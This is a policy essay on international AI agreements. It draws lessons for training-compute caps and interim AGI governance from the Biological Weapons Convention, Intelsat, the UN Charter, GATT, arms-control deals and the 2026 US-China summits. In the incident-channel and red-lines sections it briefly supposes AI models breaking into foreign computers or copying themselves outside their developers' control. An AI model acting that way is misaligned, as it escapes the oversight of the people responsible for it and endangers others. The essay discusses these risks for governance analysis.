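On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised specialists, because American governments had resisted binding verification since 2001. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025).

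The American government has published few details. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* reports that it invited other countries to join the initiative during a UN committee meeting that autumn. It also held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December, where Thomas DiNanno of the State Department suggested that AI could help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) notes that he mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI. The speakers also sidestepped questions about how to test such a system and keep governments' confidence in it.

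Fluegel argues that members should care less about the technical details than about the rare chance to involve an American president. That is reasonable as diplomacy, but AI would not solve the convention's main problem, which is access. It could help analysts compare declarations with scientific papers, purchases and satellite images, but it cannot analyse samples that a government refuses to hand over or records that a laboratory never made. Governments would also have to trust whoever built the system, and an accusation of cheating based on an American model's output would not persuade Russia or Iran.

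### The ban without the inspectors

Biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared in the 1970s, and CBW Events gives the convention much of the credit. No government now admits to having such weapons or defends a right to them. A state that wants them has to work in secret, which makes it harder to recruit scientists, train troops and threaten enemies. The convention is not the only reason, since the weapons' military drawbacks had already discouraged many armies from pursuing them. Iraq, South Africa and the Soviet Union all ran secret programmes after signing.

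Insisting on inspections in 1972 would almost certainly have meant no treaty, because the Soviet Union would not have admitted inspectors. The negotiators' mistake was to create so little pressure to add inspections later. Article IX required members to keep negotiating about chemical weapons, but no article required them to negotiate about inspections for biological weapons.

The incentives to accept inspections also differed between chemical and biological weapons. Washington and Moscow still had large chemical arsenals in 1990, so each had something to trade and wanted proof that the other was destroying its stocks. The United States had given up its biological weapons before the talks on the convention were complete. After that, a member that kept the rules could expect inspections to be a burden but to give it some reassurance, and a member that broke them had every reason to refuse.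 The ban stayed in force whether or not members agreed to inspections. If it had been due to expire after ten years, members could have made inspections a condition of renewing it, though they would also have risked losing it.

An AI agreement that capped training compute would be easier to verify than the Biological Weapons Convention, because inspectors can track chips much as they track uranium. Governments could begin with rough checks on compute and improve them later. But a limit on what models can do would start out almost as hard to verify as the ban on biological weapons, because trained models, like microbes, are easy to copy.

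The negotiators of 1972 accepted a ban without inspections because they thought a country that cheated would gain little. The Soviet programme showed that a government could disagree and spend heavily on cheating. Few governments would assume that a rival had little to gain from secretly training a more capable AI model, so governments are less likely to accept a cap that leaves all verification for later.

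## Review clauses in the charters of Intelsat and the United Nations

Governments that set up an international body in a hurry often accept a charter that favours its most powerful founders, on the promise that members will revise it later. An interim AI agreement that created an inspectorate or a joint laboratory might involve the same bargain.

Intelsat, which ran the first global system of communications satellites, began in 1964 with an American majority, and its members replaced its charter within nine years. The members of the United Nations decided in 1955 to hold a conference to review their Charter, but they have not held it. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade applied provisionally for 47 years because the planned International Trade Organization was never established.

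### An American majority

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites but trailed the Soviet Union in the space race, and it wanted a quick success. In 1962 Congress provided for a private company, Comsat, to build a global system with other countries. The government kept the talks out of the United Nations, where it expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and poorer countries to demand equal votes. It negotiated with Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia. Doyle's *International Satellite Communications and the Law*, written soon afterwards, records that the final conference, in July 1964, lasted only four days.

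The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) gave Intelsat's members ownership of the satellites in proportion to what they paid, and votes on the governing committee to match. Comsat, which signed for the United States and managed the system, began with 61%. Britain had 8.4%, and France and West Germany had 6.1% each. New members would reduce everyone's share, but their original shares could not exceed 17% in total, so the American share could fall only to just over half.

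The United States could settle routine matters with its majority. Fourteen kinds of major decision, including budgets and the choice of satellite, required both its consent and the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. If the committee had not decided within 60 days, the support required from other members fell to 8.5% for some of the most urgent decisions. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so if all three sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay those decisions but not stop them.

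### A report, a conference and a target date

Article IX set out how the members would replace these terms. The committee had to recommend permanent arrangements within a year of the global system starting to operate, and by 1 January 1969 at the latest. The US government then had three months to convene a conference. The members would try to bring the new terms into force by 1 January 1970.

The article also required that the new arrangements, whatever their form, protect existing investments, stay open to all members of the International Telecommunication Union and let every party contribute to general policy.

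Under Article XV, the interim terms would stay in force until the permanent ones replaced them. Satellite service would therefore continue if the talks overran, but the United States could keep its majority by stalling. Dissatisfied members could leave on three months' notice.

The committee reported in December 1968, and the conference opened in Washington the following February. In *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (Seavey, 1985), Washburn, who later chaired both the American delegation and the conference, recalled that Leonard Marks, the delegation's first chairman, had expected to finish in one meeting. The talks took 27 months. Japan and Australia proposed a package of compromises in 1970 that broke the deadlock, and delegates settled the remaining disputes in May 1971. The new agreement opened for signature that August and took effect on 12 February 1973, three years after the target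 date.

### What the United States gave up

The permanent terms, published in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), reduced American control in several ways.

| | Interim terms, 1964 | Permanent terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61% at first, always above half | no more than 40% |
| Blocking a major decision | the United States alone | the United States and three other governors |
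| Meeting of all member governments | none | normally every two years, with one vote each |
| Manager | Comsat | Comsat for six years, then Intelsat's own staff |
| Members' separate satellites | no procedure | allowed after consultation |

The second row follows from a new voting rule. Intelsat's board of governors could approve a proposal with two-thirds of the weighted votes, which the United States could prevent with its 40%. But the board could also approve a proposal if all but three governors agreed, regardless of their share of the votes. The United States therefore needed three allies to be sure of blocking a proposal.

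The change of manager had its own timetable. The board had to begin a study of permanent management within one year and report within four. The members had to choose a structure within five years. Comsat's contract would end after six, so Comsat could not extend its role by delaying the review.

The rules on separate satellites were the hardest to agree on. The United States wanted a single global system, while European governments wanted the option of a regional one. Under Article XIV, a member planning its own international system had to consult the others about technical interference and economic harm to Intelsat, but they could only make a recommendation. By 1985 American regulators had approved private systems, and Washburn noted that the United States could go ahead with them even if Intelsat objected.

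### Why it agreed

Before the conference, Doyle and Miller (1968) judged in *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a State Department paper, that a permanent American veto was "not obtainable" because the Europeans and probably others would object too strongly. They suggested giving it up in return for something useful, such as a guarantee that Comsat would remain manager for a set number of years, and the final bargain was close to that.

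The United States also gave up less in this concession than it seemed to. Comsat expected other countries' use of the satellites to grow faster than America's, so its share of the votes would have fallen anyway under a system that tied votes to use. The United States had also made the choices it cared about most. According to Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), it wanted satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above one point on the equator and need simpler ground stations. The simpler stations suited poorer countries, where the United States hoped to gain influence. Intelsat had covered every inhabited continent by 1969.

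A refusal might have driven members away. *INTELSAT Conference; Your Meeting with Leonard Marks on November 6, 1968* (O'Malley and O'Connell, 1968) described a French plan to turn Intelsat into a loose group of three regional systems. O'Malley and O'Connell, both White House telecommunications officials, feared that this would help the Soviet Union build a rival network in Asia. Nobody in Western Europe yet had a suitable rocket, so the two officials wanted to refuse to launch other countries' satellites unless these fitted Intelsat's aims.

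The United States could have blocked the new terms, because they needed the approval of members holding two-thirds of the shares. Article IX required it to hold the conference but not to give up its majority. It gave up the majority because it wanted a worldwide organisation and its partners had other options, though slow and expensive ones.

### The United Nations conference that never met

In 1945 many smaller countries disliked the veto that the United Nations Charter gave to the five permanent members of the Security Council. The great powers refused to give it up but accepted Article 109, which provides for a conference to review the Charter. If no conference had met before the tenth annual session of the General Assembly, the proposal to hold one would go on that session's agenda. The conference would then be held if a simple majority of the Assembly and any seven of the Council's eleven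 members voted for it.

The proposal came up in 1955, as required. The Assembly decided to hold a conference "at an appropriate time" and created a committee of all the members to recommend when and where. The Security Council agreed by nine votes to one. The Soviet Union voted against, but no permanent member could veto this decision. The committee reported until 1967 but never proposed a date.

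The committee had little reason to hurry, because any permanent member of the Security Council could veto the conference's results, though not the conference itself. Changes to the Charter must be ratified by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent ones. The Soviet Union opposed revision, and during the Cold War a conference seemed more likely to deepen the members' divisions than to produce a new Charter.

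Governments could also use the ordinary amendment procedure for changes that all five permanent members accepted. They enlarged the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen in 1965 without a review conference. In 1968 they amended Article 109 itself, raising the number of Council votes needed to call a conference from seven to nine, but they left the outdated paragraph about the General Assembly's tenth session unchanged.

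Article 109 did not assign anyone to write proposals or set a deadline for finishing, and the 1955 decision added neither. Better drafting would probably have produced a conference but not ended the veto, because any of the five permanent members could refuse the change and dissatisfied countries had no realistic way to set up a rival United Nations. The review conferences of the Biological Weapons Convention have a similar weakness, since they meet regularly but any member can block a decision.

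Some governments and campaigners want to try again. In September 2024 President Lula said Brazil was considering a proposal to call a conference under Article 109, and the Article 109 Coalition is campaigning for one. Calling a conference would require the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council. A conference could put public pressure on the permanent members, but each could still refuse to ratify the outcome.

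The reviews in MIRI's draft AI treaty would have the same limit, because the United States and China could each block an amendment. A review could help the two governments change the terms if both already wanted to, but it would give other members little power to force a change.

### A provisional trade agreement that lasted

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade did not require a conference to decide its future by a set date. Twenty-three governments negotiated tariff cuts and trade rules in 1947, which they expected to become part of a planned International Trade Organization. Eight of them began applying the agreement provisionally on 1 January 1948 because they did not want to wait for the organisation's charter.

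The agreement was easier to join because it limited what each government had to change at home. Members had to apply the tariff cuts in full, but they had to follow many of the other rules only as far as their existing laws allowed. A government could also leave on 60 days' notice. The American administration could therefore join without Congress voting on the agreement. In 1950 it gave up trying to get Congress to approve the planned organisation.

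The provisional agreement stayed in force, and its members held eight rounds of negotiations, acquired a permanent staff and developed a way to settle disputes. By the end of 1994 the agreement had 128 members, and average tariffs in the rich countries had fallen from more than 20% to around 5%.

The early compromises in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade also lasted. Members kept old laws that broke the rules, and a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling. After the World Trade Organization opened in 1995, a ruling stood unless every member agreed to reject it. The new organization also ended the general exception for old laws, but the United States kept an exemption for a 1920 law that reserves shipping between its ports for American-built vessels. That exemption is still in force, although members were supposed to review it within five years and every two years after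 that.

It took considerable pressure to replace a provisional agreement that worked. The United States and the European Community joined the new organisation and then withdrew from the old agreement, so countries that refused the new terms would have lost their guaranteed access to the two largest markets.

The trade agreement shows that provisional terms can last for decades without failing. But its members earned money from it every year, and each could answer a broken promise by raising its own tariffs. The main benefit of an AI cap would be preventing a disaster, which is harder to see. If one party cheated by training a more powerful model, the others could not undo the damage by raising their own limits.

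### Intelsat as a model for AI

Hadshar and MacAskill propose Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that performs as well as the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. People usually compare such projects to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Hadshar and MacAskill offer Intelsat as a complement to those models because they expect AGI to have mainly commercial uses. They do not claim that Intelsat is clearly the better model, or that governments should build AGI together.

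One proposal based on Intelsat is that a few allies could agree quickly on interim terms that give the United States most of the control, and leave the permanent terms for later. The United States would accept less influence later in return for speed and control over the important early decisions. Its allies would get a share of the technology and some say from the beginning.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this into a draft treaty, though it describes the details as tentative. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other founders would hold 15% between them. Most decisions would need a simple majority, and the most important would need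 two-thirds of the votes. The United States could therefore settle routine matters alone and block any major decision, as it could in Intelsat's first years.

The project would also restrict AI development elsewhere. Members could train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP only with the project's approval and with checks that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. That limit is a thousand times higher than the one in MIRI's draft. The project itself would go on to build superintelligence. Non-members that respected the limit would receive a share of the profits, and countries that did not would lose access to trade in AI.

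Under the AGI draft, all these arrangements are interim, and the members would have to make permanent ones within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Article IX of the Intelsat agreement was more specific, because it named who would write the report and who would call the conference. The AGI draft names neither and does not specify what would happen if the members missed the deadline.

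Timing is a bigger problem. The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat partly because it expected its share to shrink. A country that controlled the first AGI might instead expect its advantage to grow, and might not need its partners after five years. Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledge that the United States would be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance were increasing. The other members would have a better chance of changing the terms if the review came a few years after signature, while the project still depended on Dutch chipmaking machines and its partners' money. Finke wants an organisation to draft conditions for relaxing a cap. It would start work under the cap, so it would at least begin before one country could develop such an advantage.

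### Whether shared control would spread the technology

A serious objection to a joint project is that every government with a share would want access to its work, and every additional laboratory or official would be another target for spies. Someone who steals an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run the model on any suitable computers, whereas a satellite is hard to copy without factories and rockets. Forethought's 2026 proposal acknowledges that involving more countries could make information security harder, and the 2025 report does not settle how a project could share useful technology while restricting dangerous capabilities.

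Intelsat shared its technology selectively. Members could use inventions from its contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own system. Intelsat's founders excluded anything to do with rockets, which are closely related to missiles. An AI project could similarly share profits, votes and access to finished models while keeping the weights secret. If technically feasible, the 2026 draft would encrypt the weights and divide them among the project's founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree before anyone could use them.

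Withholding technology can also encourage others to develop it. *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)* told Comsat in January 1971 that Europe might give up its own rocket programme if it could rely on American launches. But Johnson would promise launches for a separate regional system only if two-thirds of Intelsat's members supported it, and he thought they would almost never do so against American opposition. European governments went on to develop the Ariane rocket, which first flew in 1979, and doubts about American launches were an important reason among several.

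The objection is much weaker for an agreement that only caps training, because governments could share control over the cap without jointly owning a model or sharing the technology the cap restricts. Inspectors would need to know where the chips were and how much computing each training run used, and their presence inside data centres would still create some risk of leaks.

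## What governments agreed on AI in 2026

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents and, by American accounts, to keep humans involved in major military decisions. They did not agree on a cap. President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

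| | Beijing, May | Washington, September | Shenzhen, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they agreed | to hold talks on AI | a regular dialogue and an incident channel | "minimum guardrails" and a human role in major military decisions |
| Where the terms appear | a Chinese spokesman's remarks | a separate list from each government | American interviews |
| Next date | none given | another exchange in November | none given |
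| Cap, end date or verification | none | none | none described |

At most, these are political commitments.

### An agreement to talk

The two governments described the Beijing summit differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists aircraft orders, farm purchases and two new economic boards, but does not mention AI. Two days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the presidents had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He did not mention a signed document or a date for the talks, so the agreement was probably oral.

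The accounts differed on North Korea as well as AI. The White House reported that both leaders wanted North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons, but the Arms Control Association noted that Chinese statements did not confirm this. When each side publishes its own version, neither can point to an agreed text if they later disagree about what they promised.

The United States and China had already tried an AI dialogue under President Biden, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, treated the talks as a way to manage specific risks, while China seemed to treat them more as a way to support the overall relationship, as it had treated talks on climate change.

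That difference affects how long a dialogue will probably last. China suspended the climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. If it sees AI talks the same way, it might suspend them over a dispute unrelated to AI. Xi warned Trump in Shenzhen that the United States had to handle Taiwan properly to avoid serious upheaval in relations, according to Xinhua's Russian-language account.

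### The dialogue and the incident channel

Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced the clearest written terms of the year. According to IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the American fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange by November, and a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is almost identical but calls the technology AI throughout.

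"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so an "SI incident" could involve any AI system. MIRI's draft treaty uses the word only for systems substantially smarter than humans. The White House reported that both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese government did not use it, even in its own list of what they had agreed.

The omissions in both lists matter more than the wording. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

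Governments have written more precise rules for nuclear accidents. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, they concluded a convention on early notification. It requires the state responsible for an accident to report its time, place and nature if the radioactive release could affect another country's safety. An AI version could likewise start by listing the incidents that states must report, such as a model breaking into foreign computers or copying itself outside its developer's control.

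A channel also fails if the other side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. The September list addresses part of this problem, because the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the channel before the summit, said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them.

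These are useful aims for a dialogue. If an AI system attacked a power grid by accident, the attack could look like a deliberate act of war, and a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. Shared testing methods would also help if the countries later wanted to base a limit on test results. But neither aim requires them to train smaller models or delay releases.

The September terms are close to the second stage of MIRI's six-stage route, two stages before any binding limit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that analysts similarly saw no major breakthrough but valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

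### "Minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen

According to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026), Trump wrote just before the Washington summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", referring to the US Department of Justice.

Eight weeks later his position seemed to have shifted a little. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, he told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

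Trump's other remarks that day suggest that he did not have a cap in mind. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Xi wanted them to prevent AI risks and ensure that the technology always stays under human control. His position is friendlier to an agreement than Trump's but no more specific. He could support coordination in general and still reject inspectors in Chinese data centres.

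Bessent described a firmer result the next day. In a television interview that Reuters covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he explained the agreement in three ways:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

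These are different promises. The first would cover a warship's defensive guns, some of which can already fire at incoming missiles automatically. The last would allow an AI system to choose every target in a campaign if a person had approved the start. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

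In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was clearer than the 2026 pledge, and both governments published it. The 2026 pledge would cover far more of what armies do, if the two governments could agree on a written version. It would still be very hard to verify, because an outsider cannot tell from a missile strike whether a person or a program approved the attack.

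International law sometimes holds governments to spoken promises. In 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that public statements by France's leaders had bound the country to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Those statements named a definite activity and made clear when it would end. But a promise of undefined guardrails would be almost impossible to enforce in the same way.

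The September lists had included a promise of another exchange on AI by or in November, which may have referred to the presidents' own meeting. The two sides also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The plan could define the guardrails in writing and set a date to review them, but nothing announced so far requires it to do so.

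### The tariff truce

The same governments have made much more specific promises about trade. In May 2025, American tariffs on most Chinese goods stood at 145% and Chinese tariffs on American goods at 125%. Negotiators in Geneva agreed to cut each rate by 115 percentage points, in part by suspending some of the increase for 90 days while they discussed a wider deal. The two governments have renewed the truce three times.

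| When they agreed | End date of the truce | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | August 2025 | 90 days |
| August 2025 | 10 November 2025 | 90 days |
| Autumn 2025 | 10 November 2026 | 1 year |
| September 2026 | 10 January 2027 | 2 months |

The latest date comes from *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). BigGo Finance reported that the leaders agreed in Shenzhen to maintain the truce, but Reuters expected them to decide its future in Miami.

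The truce is a working example of an interim agreement between the two countries that matter most for an AI cap. It specifies a number and an end date, and the suspended tariffs can return if nobody renews it. It has also survived serious disputes. In October 2025 China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Within weeks the two sides agreed to the one-year extension.

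China promised in that deal to effectively eliminate its current and proposed export controls on rare earths, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). The following May it was still promising to address American concerns about shortages, and the issue remained unresolved in November 2026. The United States renewed the truce anyway, which suggests that a short agreement can last even when one side is unhappy with how the other carries it out.

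The two governments can also agree on amounts that outsiders can count. China promised at the Beijing summit to buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year until 2028, prorated for the rest of 2026. The American fact sheet on that summit did not mention AI. The presidents later endorsed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, but their officials have not finished the list. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early results there could build trust.

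A more basic reason trade is easier is that each side can answer a broken promise with tariffs of its own, as under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, whereas neither could undo a secret training run. The truce therefore shows that Washington and Beijing can keep renewing a temporary deal, but it is little evidence that they could honor one that depends on inspections.

The repeated short extensions also have drawbacks, because each deadline gives both sides a chance to reopen the bargain and companies cannot plan far beyond it. With a two-month AI cap, developers could postpone their largest training runs until it ended.

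### Calls for firmer limits

Campaigners had hoped for much more by now. In September 2025 more than 200 politicians, scientists and other public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced at the United Nations. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 to prohibit certain AI uses and behaviours, and to have strong enforcement in place by then. Its suggestions included bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons and on systems that can copy themselves without human approval.

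With less than four weeks left, governments have not concluded such an agreement. The pledge Bessent described overlaps with the suggestion on nuclear weapons, but it has no published text and no means of enforcement.

A red line also differs from a cap because it forbids a use or behaviour completely. Governments may therefore find it easier to accept in principle, as they did the ban on biological weapons. But some red lines would be just as hard to check as caps. Inspectors would have to test a model thoroughly to learn whether it could copy itself, and a developer could train it to do so after they left.

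In September 2026 a group of heads of state issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Unlike petitioners, heads of state can instruct diplomats to propose a treaty text and can offer to be bound by it first. Smaller countries banned cluster munitions that way. A similar AI treaty could at least settle definitions and inspection methods before the United States and China joined.

A civil-society statement focuses on recursive self-improvement. This is a sensible priority for an urgent agreement, because faster AI research would leave governments less time to deal with every other risk. Recursive self-improvement is also hard to limit. Developers already use AI to write code and run experiments, so a rule would have to separate ordinary assistance from research done with little human involvement. Most of that work happens inside companies, hidden from satellite imagery and customers.

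In June 2026 Anthropic, a leading American AI developer that makes the Claude models, argued for making a temporary halt possible. Preparing for a halt would require less of governments than halting immediately, and it could be useful even if they never needed to halt. They could locate the large data centres, agree on what would count as stopping and practise checking it, as experts tried to do for nuclear tests in 1958 before the moratorium began.

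A company has good reasons to want governments to make these preparations. It could lose customers and perhaps researchers to competitors if it stopped alone, and it might break competition law if it agreed with them to stop together. Sceptics can fairly reply that a leading company might also gain from a halt that preserved its lead, and that it gives up little by calling for a halt to be made possible while it keeps training models. Both points are reasons for governments to write the terms themselves, but neither shows that the preparations would be a mistake.

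### The case against a deal with China

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, objects that nothing in AI can be counted the way naval tonnage was. The Washington Naval Treaty limited large ships that took years to build, whereas anyone with access to an AI model can copy its file in minutes. If the two sides cannot count what they are limiting, only the more honest one will stop.

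The objection is strong against a limit on what models can do but weaker against a limit on training compute, because inspectors can count chips. The naval treaty was also harder to verify than the comparison suggests. It had no inspectors, and both Japan and Italy built cruisers above its 10,000-ton limit while claiming to comply. Rivals have accepted limits they could measure only roughly when they thought the likely cheating was too small to change the balance between them. Whether cheating on an AI cap would matter so little depends on how much a country could gain from a training run just above the cap, which nobody knows with much confidence.

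Bessent made a different argument, telling CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead to protect the country from "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. An equal cap would let Chinese developers catch up while American ones waited at the limit. The United States had a similar lead in multiple-warhead missiles in 1970, and its negotiators would not give it up.

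An American lead in AI helps defenders, who can use the better model to find and repair flaws first. But it doesn't protect against an accident with an American model, and a government that races to stay ahead has to accept less time for testing. The lead may also shrink, as the American lead in multiple-warhead missiles did during the 1970s.

How much the United States would give up in an agreement depends partly on chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent told CNBC that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the best that China could buy under licence, and that Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If the US government believes this, it already has a way to limit China's computing power without accepting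 a limit itself.

Export controls are a poor substitute for a shared cap, though. They do nothing to slow American developers, and they encourage China to build its own chips. Bessent noted that Chinese customers had ordered few H200s while the country developed its own chips. If China eventually makes enough advanced chips at home, the controls will no longer restrict it, and the United States will no longer be able to trade chip access for a cap.

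The controls would be awkward to trade for a cap even now. Under the interim deal with Iran, the powers exchanged money for nuclear limits, and the money did not directly increase Iran's ability to enrich uranium. Better chips would directly increase China's ability to train large models, and China could keep the chips if the agreement collapsed. Tariff cuts would be a safer offer, and the two governments have just set up a board to negotiate them.

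Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argue for parallel safety work instead. Each country would develop its own tests and safeguards and share what it safely could. Neither would have to trust the other to obey a limit, and each would benefit if the other's systems became less likely to go wrong. American officials reasoned this way in the 1960s, when they spoke publicly about the electronic locks on American nuclear weapons, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones.

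Parallel work fits what Trump and Xi have agreed so far, and it could begin without a treaty. The two sides would have to choose carefully what to share, because a test for dangerous cyber abilities can also reveal how to produce them. The larger limitation is that safeguards take time, so a government that fears falling behind has a reason to skip the slowest ones. Under a purely parallel approach, it would not know whether its rival had skipped them too.

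## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The historical cases differ most in what happened by default when an agreement's term ended. In the first five below, the limits lapsed unless the parties agreed on something new, while in the other seven the existing terms continued.

| Case | Cap, or terms open to revision | Legal form | Planned length | Actual length | Verification | Default on expiry | What followed |
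|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | all nuclear tests | separate declarations | 1 year | nearly 3 years | each side's own instruments | free to test | a burst of tests, then the 1963 ban |
| Missile freeze, 1972 | missile launchers | binding agreement | 5 years | 5 years, then 9 more of promises | satellites | no limits | SALT II, never in force |
| New START, 2011 | deployed warheads, missiles and bombers | treaty | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 15 years | satellites, and inspectors until 2020 | no limits | no new treaty |
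| Iran interim deal, 2014 | uranium enrichment | political commitment | 6 months | nearly 2 years | international inspectors | no limits, and sanctions could return | the 2015 deal |
| Comprehensive Iran deal, 2016 | centrifuges and enriched uranium | political commitment | 10 to 15 years for the main caps | about 3 years | international inspectors | caps end one by one | UN sanctions in 2025, war in 2026 |
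| Partial test ban, 1963 | all but underground tests | treaty | unlimited | still in force | each side's own instruments | no expiry | full ban of 1996, not in force |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | biological weapons | treaty | unlimited | still in force | none | no expiry | no inspections so far |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | two types of experiment | scientists' open letter | until early 1975 | 7 months | none | pause continues | safety guidelines |
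| Virus research funding pause, 2014 | new US grants for some experiments | government policy | under 1 year | 3 years and 2 months | control of grants | pause continues | expert review of proposals |
| Intelsat interim terms, 1964 | American majority | binding agreement | about 5 years | over 8 years | not needed | terms continue | permanent terms in 1973 |
| UN Charter, 1945 | great-power veto | treaty | vote on a review in 1955 | still in force | not needed | terms continue | no review conference |
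| General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, 1948 | tariffs | treaty applied provisionally | until a trade organisation opened | 47 years | members' complaints | terms continue | World Trade Organization |

### Whether deadlines helped

Governments often missed their deadlines for the next agreement, but in several cases they still reached one. The comprehensive Iran deal came a year after the interim deal's first term ended. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II 20 months after the missile freeze expired, and Intelsat's permanent terms took effect three years late.

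Where governments set no deadline for the next treaty, it took far longer. They signed the Chemical Weapons Convention 21 years after promising to negotiate it, and they finished the text of a full test ban 33 years after the partial one. This comparison overstates the effect of deadlines, because governments set them more readily when they already expect to agree. In 1963 nobody could see how to settle the dispute over inspections, and a deadline in the treaty would not have changed that.

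New START had a firm end date and still has no successor. Kommersant reported in August 2026 that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and a source told the newspaper that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. When the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein noted in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) that the two sides seemed to agree on little about a future deal. A deadline can hurry governments that are already negotiating terms, but the United States and Russia had not agreed on which countries and weapons a new treaty should cover.

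Deadlines had the most force when a government would immediately lose something by missing them. Iran would have lost its regular payments and remained without access to most of its foreign reserves. In 1955, by contrast, UN members lost nothing by agreeing to hold a conference later.

### What grew outside the caps

In the nuclear cases, activity moved to whatever the cap left out. After 1963 the superpowers tested underground, and after 1972 they put more warheads on each missile. The 1972 missile freeze expressly allowed modernisation. Its negotiators tried to limit missile size by agreeing that silos could be enlarged by no more than 10 to 15%, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the text, but this did not stop the Soviet Union from deploying the much larger SS-19.

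The caps caused only part of this shift, because governments tend to accept limits on things they no longer much want to build. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes how the United States was already concentrating on multiple warheads while the Soviet Union overtook it in land-based missiles. Similarly, if AI developers readily accepted a cap on training compute, it might be because they already expected most of their progress to come from better algorithms.

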